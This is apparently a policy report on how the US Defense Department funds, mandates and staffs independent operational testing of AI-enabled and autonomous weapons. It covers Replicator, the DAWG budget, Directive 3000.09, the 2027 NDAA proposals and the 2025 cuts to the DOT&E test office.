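The program office might also have some spare research money. According to Lofgren and colleagues, in 2022 a new research effort needed prior approval from Congress if its lifetime cost would exceed $10 million, while a smaller one needed only a letter of notification. The $6 million test alone would fall under that limit, but two years of retests would push the total over it.

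Over time, those retests cost more than the original test. If the supplier retrains the module every three months and each limited retest costs $900,000, the program will spend $3.6 million a year on retests and match the cost of the original test in 20 months. On that schedule, the supplier will release seven updates between April 2027 and March 2029, so the operational test will examine the eighth version of the module.

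An $8 million simulator could cut each retest to $150,000. It would pay for itself after 11 retests, which would take one program nearly three years. Four programs with similar modules could recover the cost within nine months, but only if all four agreed in advance to share it.

Meanwhile, a commander who has seen the field trial may want the module now. If the Army finds operating money for a few dozen licences, the module could be in use by the end of 2027, more than a year before anyone can pay for the test.

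The result depends on the assumption that the drone program had not set aside research money for upgrades. If its managers had asked in 2025 for a general upgrade fund and Congress had approved it, the test could start in the summer of 2027. The budget calendar makes this harder but not impossible.

### How the Pentagon funded Replicator and its successor

The Department of Defense launched the Replicator initiative without waiting for the normal budget. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced in August 2023 that the department would field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. She said soon afterwards that it would not ask for new money in fiscal 2024. Three months after the launch, the funding was still uncertain, according to *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023).

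Three accounts agree that the department eventually found about $500 million for the first year, but they differ on where it came from. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) divides the total into a $300 million request to move money from other purposes and $200 million in new appropriations. Albon (2024), in *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill*, gives the same figure for new money and notes that Hicks had predicted far more. The Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024) instead states that about $300 million came from the appropriations act, in support of the department's request to move money, and the rest from existing powers.

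The Defense Department asked for another $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2025. Senate appropriators backed the full amount and raised the possibility of more, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate appropriators recommend ‘full funding’ for Replicator* (2024).

Replicator had its first money within about eight months, which suggests that a determined deputy secretary can get around the budget calendar. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had told a House hearing that the acquisition system could meet such a schedule only in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budgeting rules. The department still had fielded only hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline, according to a former official cited by the Congressional Research Service. The exact number is classified.

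The Congressional Research Service gives no figure for what Replicator spent on testing, but its analyst lists questions that Congress might ask about the chosen systems, such as whether they can fly far enough for a war in the Pacific and cope with the weather there. An operational test should answer those questions. The department's inspector general announced a review in July 2024 that may address them, but it was still under way in January 2026, after the deadline had passed. Some of the chosen systems, including the Switchblade 600 attack drone, were existing products, so earlier tests may have answered some of the questions.

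The public had little information about safety reviews. A 2012 directive requires a formal assessment before the Defense Department deploys a fully autonomous lethal weapon. When Bajak asked whether any such assessment was under way, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say.

In 2025 the department moved Replicator's drones from the Defense Innovation Unit to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command. DroneXL (2026) quotes the Pentagon statement that confirmed the move. Replicator's second effort, on defence against small drones, went to a separate task force.

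Only $1 billion of the group's $54.6 billion request for fiscal 2027 is in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion as follows.

| Part of the request | $ billion | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
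| Asset purchases | 16.9 | Drones for use in the air, on land and at sea |
| Counter-drone systems | 14.4 | Protection for more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, containers and transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software that lets drones work together, including test activities |
| Force generation | 4.3 | People, exercises, integration and upkeep |

The overview mentions testing in only one of the five parts, the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, where development and testing are supposed to happen in parallel. It gives no separate amount for testing. A Pentagon official who described the request to Task & Purpose listed procurement, operations, training, upkeep and "enabling capabilities". The last of these might include testing. Classified documents may contain more detail. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials had said little about the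 group's progress and functions.

*Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said DAWG staff were with companies "live right now", testing systems and giving feedback. This developmental testing is useful and involves testers early, but it is not independent, because the group that gives the feedback also chooses what to buy.

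The request is also unusual because all of it is research money, including the money to buy drones in bulk. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, said the department can buy items with research money but typically does not buy a large lot of one thing. If Congress agrees, the group could pay for a prototype, an operational test, a production run and retests from the same account. That would remove much of the usual budget obstacle, so it would be hard to blame separate accounts if the group then fielded drones without independent tests.

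The group might still have trouble paying for retests in later years. Breaking Defense suggested that fiscal 2027 could be a one-year surge, and Hurst said that the department had put one-time increases in the reconciliation request. Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*, reported that Senate appropriators were already doubtful in June 2026 about another defence reconciliation bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress on drones needs steady yearly increases, not "one-time infusions of cash alone". The House Appropriations Committee put $1 billion for the group in its own bill, which would be more than four times the previous year's amount but less than 2 percent of the request.

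Funding is also uncertain for the department's planned autonomous warfare command. Its start-up money is supposed to come from the reconciliation bill, whose passage was still in doubt in late October (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). Senators had proposed their own version of a drone command in June, which a committee staffer told Defense One (2026) would have special test authorities and limited power to buy equipment. Such a command could experiment quickly, but it would be testing products it had bought and meant to use.

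### How large is the gap?

Not everyone in the military thinks the transition gap is a serious problem. Lieutenant General Shaun Morris, who then led the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, said that the valley of death "has a branding problem" (Luckenbaugh, *Valley of Death Isn’t 'That Big of a Problem,' Military Official Says*). He argued that a service needs time to work out whether a prototype solves one of its problems, and that even a good technology may not be worth buying in quantity.

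Mignano and Mayer, researchers at RAND, use electric aircraft that take off vertically to show how hard it is for a new technology to find a sponsor in the Air Force. Yet RAND did not recommend that the Air Force buy them on a large scale, because their military usefulness was still uncertain. A company that builds such aircraft might say it had fallen into the valley of death between prototype and production, even though the Air Force had good reason not to buy them in large numbers.

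The available numbers are inconclusive. More than half of the Defense Innovation Unit's projects have led to fielded technology, according to the unit's own figures, which Mignano and Mayer cite. That rate is quite high for experimental work, but it doesn't show how long those projects waited or how many of the rest deserved to fail. A high transition rate is a good sign for testing only if the products were tested before they were fielded.

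People also disagree about what makes a prototype successful. Seraphin and Halcrow (2025), in *From Breakthroughs to the Battlefield*, surveyed more than 200 people, mostly from industry, and nearly 40 percent ranked a move into a regular purchasing program as the most important measure of success. The department's own prototyping guide does not formally list this as a benefit and puts more weight on learning and failing quickly. The Army could therefore count a prototype as a success because it showed the Army what not to buy, while the company counted it as a failure. Seraphin and Halcrow also found that the department keeps poor records of what happens to prototypes.

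Morris has a point about the general gap, since some of the delay is usefully spent choosing among prototypes. The argument is weaker for testing, because if the services need that time to evaluate prototypes, someone has to pay for the evaluation, and nobody can do so in the worked example.

James Geurts, a former head of acquisition for Special Operations Command, described a quicker arrangement at the same event. The squadron that was about to deploy with a system also ran its operational test, so the crew trained while testing. This probably saves money too, but the testers want the equipment and need it by a set date, so the arrangement works best as an addition to an independent test.

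### Money, timing, skills and data

GAO blames most delays on unrealistic program plans rather than test budgets. In the December 2025 report, it compared testing to a "canary in the coal mine". Tests reveal faults that the plans did not allow for, and then costs rise and schedules slip. More test money would not fix such a plan, though it might expose the faults sooner.

GAO found that programs often involve testers too late. Officials from nearly half of the weapon programs it examined said they had not asked testers for advice while writing the acquisition strategy, the document that sets out how the program will buy and develop the system. If the contract then doesn't require the supplier to provide test data and digital models, the government may have to bargain for them later. Air Force testers said this bargaining had sometimes taken an extra year. Army testers said they have to go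 through the program manager to get data.

Test organisations cause some of the delay themselves. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that, historically, testers did not usually share their findings until the final report was signed. Developers could have used that time to fix faults.

The shortage of people with digital skills is hard to compare with a two-year wait for money, because GAO does not quantify the shortage. Officials in several services said that they struggle to compete with private salaries for these people, and the operational test office's plan called for new guidance on testing AI. A poorly trained team could spend the full $6 million in the worked example without ever searching for the inputs that make the model fail.

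GAO's 13 recommendations would change policy more than budgets. The department accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The programs GAO studied include an aircraft carrier and a training jet, which have large budgets and take many years. A small AI project that started in an innovation unit may have quite different problems.

For a new prototype without a program budget, money is probably a tighter limit on testing than access to the supplier's data. In the worked example, if the Army received the $6 million in April 2027 but the prototype contract gave testers no right to the data, bargaining for it could take a year, and the test would begin in 2028. If testers had instead helped to write the contract and had all the data they needed, but no money, they could plan the test well but would still have to wait until March 2029.

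In an established program that has already set aside money for its tests, involving testers late and missing data are probably bigger problems than a lack of funding. They can delay the program by a year, and a larger test budget would not recover that time. They are also cheaper to fix, because asking for data costs much less before a contract is signed than afterwards.

Replicator received money unusually fast and still missed its target by a wide margin, which suggests that some limits have little to do with testing or budgets. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, says that mass production of autonomous drones would need non-Chinese parts that do not yet exist, as well as new training and supply arrangements. It expects software-only AI tools to be easier to expand, but also to face technical limits and institutional inertia.

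Retesting also matters most for software, where the funding needed depends partly on what data testers can get. In the example, the program needs $3.6 million a year as long as the supplier keeps updating the module. A simulator could cut this to $600,000, but testers can build a useful one only if the contract lets them see how the module works.

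## Which AI systems must an independent office test?

US law requires an independent operational test only for the largest weapon programs. Whether a program must be tested depends on its expected cost, its acquisition pathway and whether the product is a weapon. The relevant sections of the U.S. Code do not mention AI, and most AI projects are probably too small or run under rules that exclude them.

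The vehicle-recognition module in the worked example is far below the threshold. If nobody funded its operational test, the Army could still field it without breaking the law on major programs.

### The test before full-rate production

Under the production rule in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a program must stay at low-rate production until its initial operational test is complete. The rule covers major weapon programs, large parts of those programs that the department manages separately, and elements of the missile defence system. It contains no waiver for the test, although Congress has since made exceptions elsewhere.

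The U.S. Code defines low-rate production as the smallest quantity that supplies articles for the test, establishes a production base and allows an orderly increase in production. If the planned quantity exceeds 10 percent of the total, the Secretary of Defense must tell Congress why.

The director of the operational test office approves the test plan and also decides how many units a major program has to buy for the test. A program office that budgeted for four drones may have to buy ten. For smaller programs, the service test agency sets the number.

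The production rule applies once in a program's life. After the full-rate decision, it does not require another initial test when the supplier retrains a model or when the program adds an AI module to an aircraft that has been in production for years. Under the live-fire rules, the U.S. Code also requires survivability or lethality tests for certain improvements to existing systems. But those tests assess how well a system protects its crew or destroys its target, so an update to target-recognition software would rarely require one.

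### Which programs count as major?

The U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* defines a program as major if the Secretary of Defense estimates that it will eventually need more than $1 billion for research and development, or more than $4.5 billion for procurement, in fiscal 2024 dollars. The lower threshold is more than 80 times the value of the Defense Innovation Unit's average prototype agreement. The Secretary can also designate a cheaper program as major.

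The definition of a major program excludes middle tier programs, programs on the software pathway, certain business systems and highly sensitive classified programs, however much they cost. The dollar thresholds also do not apply to an "automated information system", whether the department buys it as a product or as a service. An AI planning assistant for every military headquarters could therefore cost $2 billion and still not be major unless the Secretary designated it as such. Even if the Secretary did, the production rule would not apply, because it covers only weapon systems.

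The choice of pathway therefore affects whether a system must be independently tested. As a single traditional program, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's $4.5 billion software effort would be more than four times the research threshold. If the department ran it on the software pathway, or as a series of middle tier projects, it would not count as major. Officials may have good reasons to prefer a faster pathway, and nothing suggests that they usually choose one to avoid a test, but the effect on the legal duty to test is the same whatever their reasons.

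### How a program gets onto the oversight list

The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* lets the director of the operational test office designate a program as major for operational testing even if it does not meet the general definition. The office also keeps an oversight list, which the law does not mention, and approves the test plans of the programs on it.

The department's 2020 instruction on testing gave three grounds for listing a program: it was major or nearly major in size, Congress or the department had a strong interest in it, or it provided a critical combat capability or a militarily significant change to an existing weapon. The last ground could cover many AI projects, but the director decides whether to list them, and the list has shrunk since 2025.

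A designated program needs the same plan approval and report to Congress as any other major program. Read literally, the ban on contractor staff helping to run the test does not cover it, because Congress tied that ban to the narrower definition of a major program. The department could still apply the ban by policy.

When a program is not on the list, its service decides how much operational testing it gets. The director can still see the results and send observers to the test, but cannot block the test plan beforehand. The office's annual report must also assess any waivers of testing requirements that year, so Congress may learn of them.

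### Duties under each pathway

The table covers the acquisition pathways and two other ways of buying that are not pathways for weapons. "Listed" means the program is on the operational test office's oversight list.

| Route | Who must test | Who can waive or reduce testing |
|---|---|---|
| Major capability | Service test agency, under a plan the director approves | Nobody under the production rule; the Secretary can waive full live-fire tests |
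| Middle tier | The service arranges a demonstration; the director approves the plan if the program is listed | The service's acquisition officials, unless it is listed |
| Software | The program office and users, continuously; the director approves the strategy if it is listed | The official in charge of the program, unless it is listed |
| Urgent | Testers make a quick operational assessment under the director's procedures | The Secretary, for some combat emergencies |
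| Prototype agreement | Whoever the agreement names | The agency and the company, by changing the agreement |
| AI bought as a service | No fixed tester; usually the buying office | The buying office |

For the middle tier, Congress asked the department to set up a process for demonstrating and evaluating prototypes in an operational environment, but did not require an independent agency to run it. A rapid prototyping program can also leave working prototypes with the unit that tried them, so troops may rely on a system before anyone has decided whether to produce it. The vehicle-recognition module could legally follow this route, with its sponsor judging the demonstration.

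A program on the software pathway is supposed to deliver usable software within a year of first committing money, and at least once a year after that. Automated tests check each release, and users periodically assess whether the software is worth having. The automated tests suit AI well in some respects because they can be rerun after every update. But users are not independent evaluators, and they may not notice a fault that appears only in weather or terrain they haven't encountered. The pathway became much more important in March 2025, when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made it the preferred route for software in both business systems and weapons.

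The 2002 law on urgent purchases, as Congress first wrote it, called for an operational assessment under procedures set by the director. Officials deciding whether to deploy an item had to be told of its deficiencies, but no deficiency could be the determining factor in their decision. This rule reflects the purpose of urgent purchases, since a jammer that works half the time may save lives if the alternative is no jammer. The rule is harder to defend for an AI targeting aid, because an unreliable one may leave a unit worse off than having none.

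A prototype agreement is a type of contract, not an acquisition pathway, so it does not create or remove a duty to test. A drone on the oversight list stays there even if a company built its software under such an agreement. For a stand-alone prototype, the agreement usually defines success. The law on these agreements does not require an operational test before a follow-on production award.

AI bought as a service fits the testing laws worst. The department pays for access, while the supplier keeps the model and may update it at any time. There is no production decision to hold up, and the rules for commercial models are mostly separate from those for weapons. Testing therefore depends on the contract. Yet defence officials told GAO that their policies did not require them to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing and data rights had worked. One buying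 office may therefore repeat another's mistake.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are subject to additional rules regardless of cost. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, applies to weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It sets fewer requirements for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected.

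Both kinds must go through rigorous hardware and software checks, then realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests are meant to show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. The deputy secretary can waive either review in cases of urgent military need.

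Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems that work under human supervision, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Exempt weapons must still be tested.

The directive covers updates better than the production rule does. After a software change, including one that results from machine learning, testers must repeat earlier tests to check that the change has not damaged safety features, and must test any new behaviour. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially.

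None of the officials who approve a weapon is an independent tester. The reviewers depend heavily on evidence from the service that wants the weapon, and two of the under secretaries oversee its development or purchase. For weapons on its oversight list, the operational test office judges whether testing has met the standard, but the service can arrange the tests of other weapons itself. The directive therefore does more to ensure that weapons are tested than to control who tests them.

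It also covers only weapons. Software that recommends targets to an officer may influence who is killed as much as an autonomous drone does, but it does not select and engage targets itself. If a person makes the final choice, the software can stay outside the senior review, even when that person has ten seconds to decide and no other source of information.

### What the AI testing manual adds

The department's Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, followed in December 2024. Its main contribution is guidance on how to test these systems. Testers should evaluate the AI together with the rest of the system and its users, consider how an enemy might deceive it, and plan to keep testing after the system is fielded.

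A manual has more force inside the department than a guidebook, but it does not change which programs the law treats as major, and the department can revise it without asking Congress. A tester on a listed program can use it to insist on better tests, but an office that buys a small AI tool outside the list has much less reason to worry about it.

### The alternative test pathway

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 created the alternative test pathway, which exempts designated programs and new software programs from the initial operational test. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes it as a pathway for "new warfighting capabilities". According to commentary on the bill in War on the Rocks, the provision is section 218, and it allows certain software and fast-moving programs to use the pathway but does not guarantee them access.

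Even without the exemption, the production rule did not normally apply to software programs, because the definition of a major program already left out the software pathway. The exemption matters more for programs the director would otherwise have designated, and most for designated weapon programs that would have counted as major on cost alone.

A reasonable argument for the change is that testers might learn more about a frequently updated model from several smaller tests than from one large one. But the initial test also forces a program to stop until someone outside it has tested the product. A series of smaller tests is a fair replacement only if independent testers take part, the program pays for them and a bad result can hold up fielding.

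The U.S. Senate is already trying to revise the pathway. The title of Section 211 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), its defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027, refers to "Improving the requirement" for it. The bill came out of committee six months after the pathway became law, so the committee can have had little experience to base the changes on. Section 802 would also withhold some money until the department reports on its use of the software acquisition pathway and revises it.

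### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

In its October 2026 report on responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, GAO examined whether project offices know about the requirements and apply them. It surveyed ten parts of the department, such as services and defence agencies, and asked each about one selected AI project. They responded between June 12 and August 14, 2025, and GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

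The projects went beyond office software to include target recognition and counter-camouflage, Eisner (2026) reported for NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. GAO also lists agentic AI, which is software that can carry out a series of steps on its own.

In four of the ten projects, respondents told GAO that no requirement matched the department's responsible AI tenets. These are six broad priorities from a 2021 memo, covering matters such as governance, staff skills and troops' trust in the systems they use. In three projects, respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while respondents in the other seven said someone would.

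| Finding | Projects out of ten |
|---|---|
| No requirement matched the responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| Unsure whether outputs would have continuous monitoring | 3 |
| Office had not identified operational risks | 4 |
| Had set up oversight bodies in guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |

Nine of the department's ten components had set up oversight bodies or started to, but only six respondents said that their office had identified operational risks. It is hard to plan a useful test without knowing what might go wrong. The answers about monitoring are also worrying, because a model's test results can go out of date after deployment.

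Central coordination also lapsed when the department's Responsible AI Working Council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials at four of the components told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the pause. The council has since resumed meeting, but without a charter that sets out its duties or how often it should meet. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division that supports this work had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

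GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing, and the department agreed to both. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI, which implies that GAO did not expect agreement alone to be enough.

Ten projects cannot show how common these problems are. GAO did not choose them at random, and it warned against applying the results to the whole department. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

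The survey can show that gaps existed in the projects that someone was prepared to answer questions about. But the components themselves supplied the answers, and a respondent who did not know about monitoring may have been the wrong person to ask. A project can also ignore the tenets and still go through a demanding operational test. The reported results do not give the number of projects that had an independent test, which would be the most useful figure here.

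The policy has also changed since the survey. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy put more weight on speed and changed the emphasis of responsible AI, which, according to GAO, now involves using models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. A project office that fully met the 2021 tenets might therefore have to rewrite some of its requirements, and repeating the survey in 2027 might not measure the same thing.

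### The House and Senate proposals of 2026

Both chambers of Congress have proposed stronger rules for testing autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The House proposal would direct the Secretary of Defense to update the department's policy, while the Senate proposal would write the review process into law.

Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (May 2026 text) would give the Secretary a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related guidance. The new policy would have to cover AI that supports or "materially" influences decisions about the use of force, including planning, developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending an attack. This would close much of the gap in coverage of software that advises a human operator.

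Officials would sort systems by factors such as mission, autonomy and the consequences of failure, and set requirements for each category. Operational testing would have to be proportional to the risk. The policy would also need rules for overriding a system, keeping auditable records and handling systems with temporary approval.

The House text does not specify who should run the tests, mention the operational test office, or require testers to be independent of the program. According to the committee's summary, updated systems would get "rapid revalidation", a quick check that a changed system still works. But the bill itself calls for "criteria and procedures for rapidly fielding capabilities" after a material change to software, models or data. The Secretary could make a retest part of those procedures or write a policy that mainly speeds up fielding.

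The bill would require the Secretary to report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032, listing which systems the department had approved, restricted or suspended, along with any significant effects on resources. Existing programs could continue while officials wrote the new policy.

The section just before it would create a framework for quickly putting AI models onto platforms that the whole department shares. It would keep all existing test requirements in force, but this adds little for products that have few requirements. The Chief Digital and AI Office would also have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, approve, deploy and update these systems. Having to report these times every year will probably make managers pay attention to speed.

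According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's one-sentence description, its proposal would put the department's review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into law, with standards for human judgment, requirements for validation and testing, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. The House bill also includes an incident reporting program.

The Senate approach would be harder for a future Secretary to undo. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive a directive on its own, as long as the new version complies with the law, while changing a statute requires another vote in Congress. But a detailed statute could go out of date quickly, and Congress would have to amend it each time. The effect of either proposal on independent testing depends on whether the final wording names a tester and specifies what happens when a system fails.

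Neither proposal was law by early December 2026. The Senate bill and the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out of committee on June 15, and lawmakers were still considering what to put in the final act. The two chambers have to agree on one text, so they could still change or drop either proposal. If they do not pass a final text before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, both bills will lapse and the next Congress will have to start again.

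## What did the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's test office change?

In May 2025 Hegseth cut most of the civilian posts in the operational test office but left its legal duties unchanged. Meeting those duties takes people who can read the test plans, watch the tests and analyse the results. By early 2026 the office had about half its earlier civilian posts and oversaw about a third fewer programs. It still approved test plans and published unfavourable findings, but its staff said they were covering weapons they did not know well.

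The 2025 cuts are the closest thing to an experiment on how much independent testing depends on capacity. The experiment is rough because the department was also changing its acquisition rules, and there was no similar office that kept its staff for comparison.

### The memorandum of May 27, 2025

Hegseth gave his reasons in a two-page memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, and that these affected the department's ability to get the best systems to troops quickly.

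Hegseth ordered the office to drop those functions and shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. The office had seven days to send layoff notices and end contractor support. It could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary. Hegseth also placed the office's senior executives on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties.

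The memorandum claimed savings of more than $300 million a year, without showing a calculation. That would be most of the office's budget, which CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* (2025) put at about $377 million. But Congress gave the office only $12.6 million less for fiscal 2026 than for fiscal 2025, and even the fiscal 2027 request would cut less than $300 million from the 2025 level.

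### Why the staff counts differ

GAO audited the reorganisation between January and June 2026. The authorised civilian posts in its table, whether filled or vacant, total 89 before the memorandum, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
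| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber team is almost back to its old size, but land warfare, once the largest unit, has 5 posts out of 19. The land warfare unit would probably handle the Army's vehicle-recognition module from the worked example if it were ever on the oversight list.

Other published figures count different things. GAO's briefing slides start from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of which were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The 37 posts missing from GAO's table may have belonged to units that no longer exist. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office had closed two directorates,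 one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

Most early news stories gave a total of 94 staff, made up of 82 civilians and 12 military personnel according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). CBS News counted 118 civilian employees. The cut in civilians was therefore between 63 and 76 percent, depending on the starting figure, before the office regained some posts. The "more than 50 percent" in early reports compares all 94 staff with the roughly 45 who were supposed to remain.

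The cuts also left the office with lower-ranking deputy directors. The deputies had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to two-star generals in dealings with the services. Action officers, the staff who assess individual programs, took on the deputy roles in addition to their own work. GAO's slides, quoted in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), link the deputies' former rank to how relevant the services considered the office to testing decisions. The current director told GAO he was trying to turn the deputy roles into senior supervisory posts.

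### Why 92 programs left the oversight list

The oversight list of the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year. Some turnover is normal. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E added 25 systems and removed 26, according to its *Executive Summary* for that year.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the fall in the number of programs under oversight to the office's review of every program and its merging of some entries. The review used much the same three grounds as the department's 2020 instruction, but the office seems to have applied them more strictly. GAO found that other programs left because they had finished testing or the department had cancelled them, and that in some cases the office had decided oversight was no longer necessary.

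The 92 departures therefore cannot all be attributed to the staff cuts. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, were still asking Hegseth what part the cuts had played.

The Aerosol Vapor Chemical Agent Detector, a portable device that warns troops of chemical weapons, shows how hard it can be to judge which programs to remove from the list. After the detector's operational test ended in August 2024, the program changed the software to improve detection and reduce false alarms, and added a heat sink to prevent overheating. In its annual report entry on the detector, the office wrote that it had removed the device from the list in July 2025 because development had stabilised, but also that the program had not finished the retests needed for an accurate evaluation. A decision on full-rate production was due in March 2026.

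Published counts of the list differ. On August 5, 2025, the department told Warren that the list held 251 programs. Two days later the office posted a new list with 94 programs missing, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports a fall from 251 to 152. The 152 figure covers only operational testing, while the higher total of 173 includes programs that stayed on the list just for live-fire testing.

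In an October 2025 letter, Warren and Norcross valued the programs removed at at least $74.5 billion (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The programs included the Army's planned replacement for part of its Black Hawk helicopter fleet and several missile-warning systems. The services now decide how to test them.

Shortening the list of programs spared the remaining staff much of the extra work. Before the cuts, there were about three programs for each civilian post in GAO's table, and by January 2026 there were just under four. Had the list stayed at 265 programs, there would have been almost six. These ratios are crude because they include front office staff and leave out contractors, who did much of the analysis.

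Coverage is thinnest in the middle tier pathway, where the law requires the least. Only 15 of roughly 110 middle tier efforts were on the office's oversight list in February 2026, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 for the office to oversee more of them. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Without a count from before the cuts, the February figure does not show whether coverage fell.

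### Contractor analysts and the test data they held

The office relied heavily on the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research centre that works for the government. In early June 2025 IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, wrote to staff that the department was ending all of the institute's tasks for the office and that IDA could not keep its size without the money. CBS News reported that the institute had decided to shrink but had not yet dismissed anyone.

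Estimates of the office's contract staff range from 100 to 200, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). Some worked for other organisations, such as the research company MITRE. The office therefore probably lost more people through cancelled contracts than through layoffs.

IDA also managed the department's raw test data. When its contract work stopped, action officers lost access to the central data store for about two months, just as they were taking over programs from colleagues who had left. The director still had a legal right to see the data, but that right was of little use without a working way to access them. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the department needs its own data store.

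The remaining staff had fewer secure rooms as well, which made it harder to oversee classified programs.

### AI testing with fewer specialists

The office continued some of its AI work. In fiscal 2025 it completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. The office also reported that a team it runs jointly with the Defense Intelligence Agency kept developing models of AI-driven threats. Testers need these models to evaluate electronic warfare systems, which jam or deceive enemy radar and communications and increasingly use AI.

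Action officers also told GAO that the office now lacked expertise in electronic warfare. If nobody can tell whether a test used a threat model properly, even a good model is of limited use.

DOT&E's annual report lists other needs across the department. Testers of AI-enabled systems need more skill in software integration and data analysis, and cyber test teams need people who understand machine learning. The office also wants a credible simulated range for autonomous systems. It plans to study the department's test workforce to find out what expertise the recent reductions removed. Some of these needs predate the cuts, since the office had been calling for new ways to test complex software for several years.

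The clearest recorded case of lost oversight is from August 2025, when the operational test office could not observe a cyber assessment of the department's Microsoft 365 office software "due to staffing shortages". The Joint Interoperability Test Command, a military test organisation, carried out the assessment.

The same part of the annual report also shows gaps in testing that more staff at the operational test office could not have fixed, because the tests were not funded. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, had not paid for operational tests of the phone and video services that went with the software. It also did not pay that year for an operational test of the systems that check users' identities.

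### Did the office do less?

The office's output barely fell in the year of the cuts, and by some measures it rose.

| Work completed | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test strategies and master plans approved | 24 | 28 |
| Individual test plans approved | 65 | 87 |
| Reports published | 47 | 43 |
| – of which evaluations of systems | 29 | 28 |

Nearly eight months of fiscal 2025 had passed when Hegseth signed the memorandum, so the staff in place before the cuts did much of this work. Fiscal 2026 will be the first full year under the new arrangement. The counts also don't measure how closely anyone read a plan.

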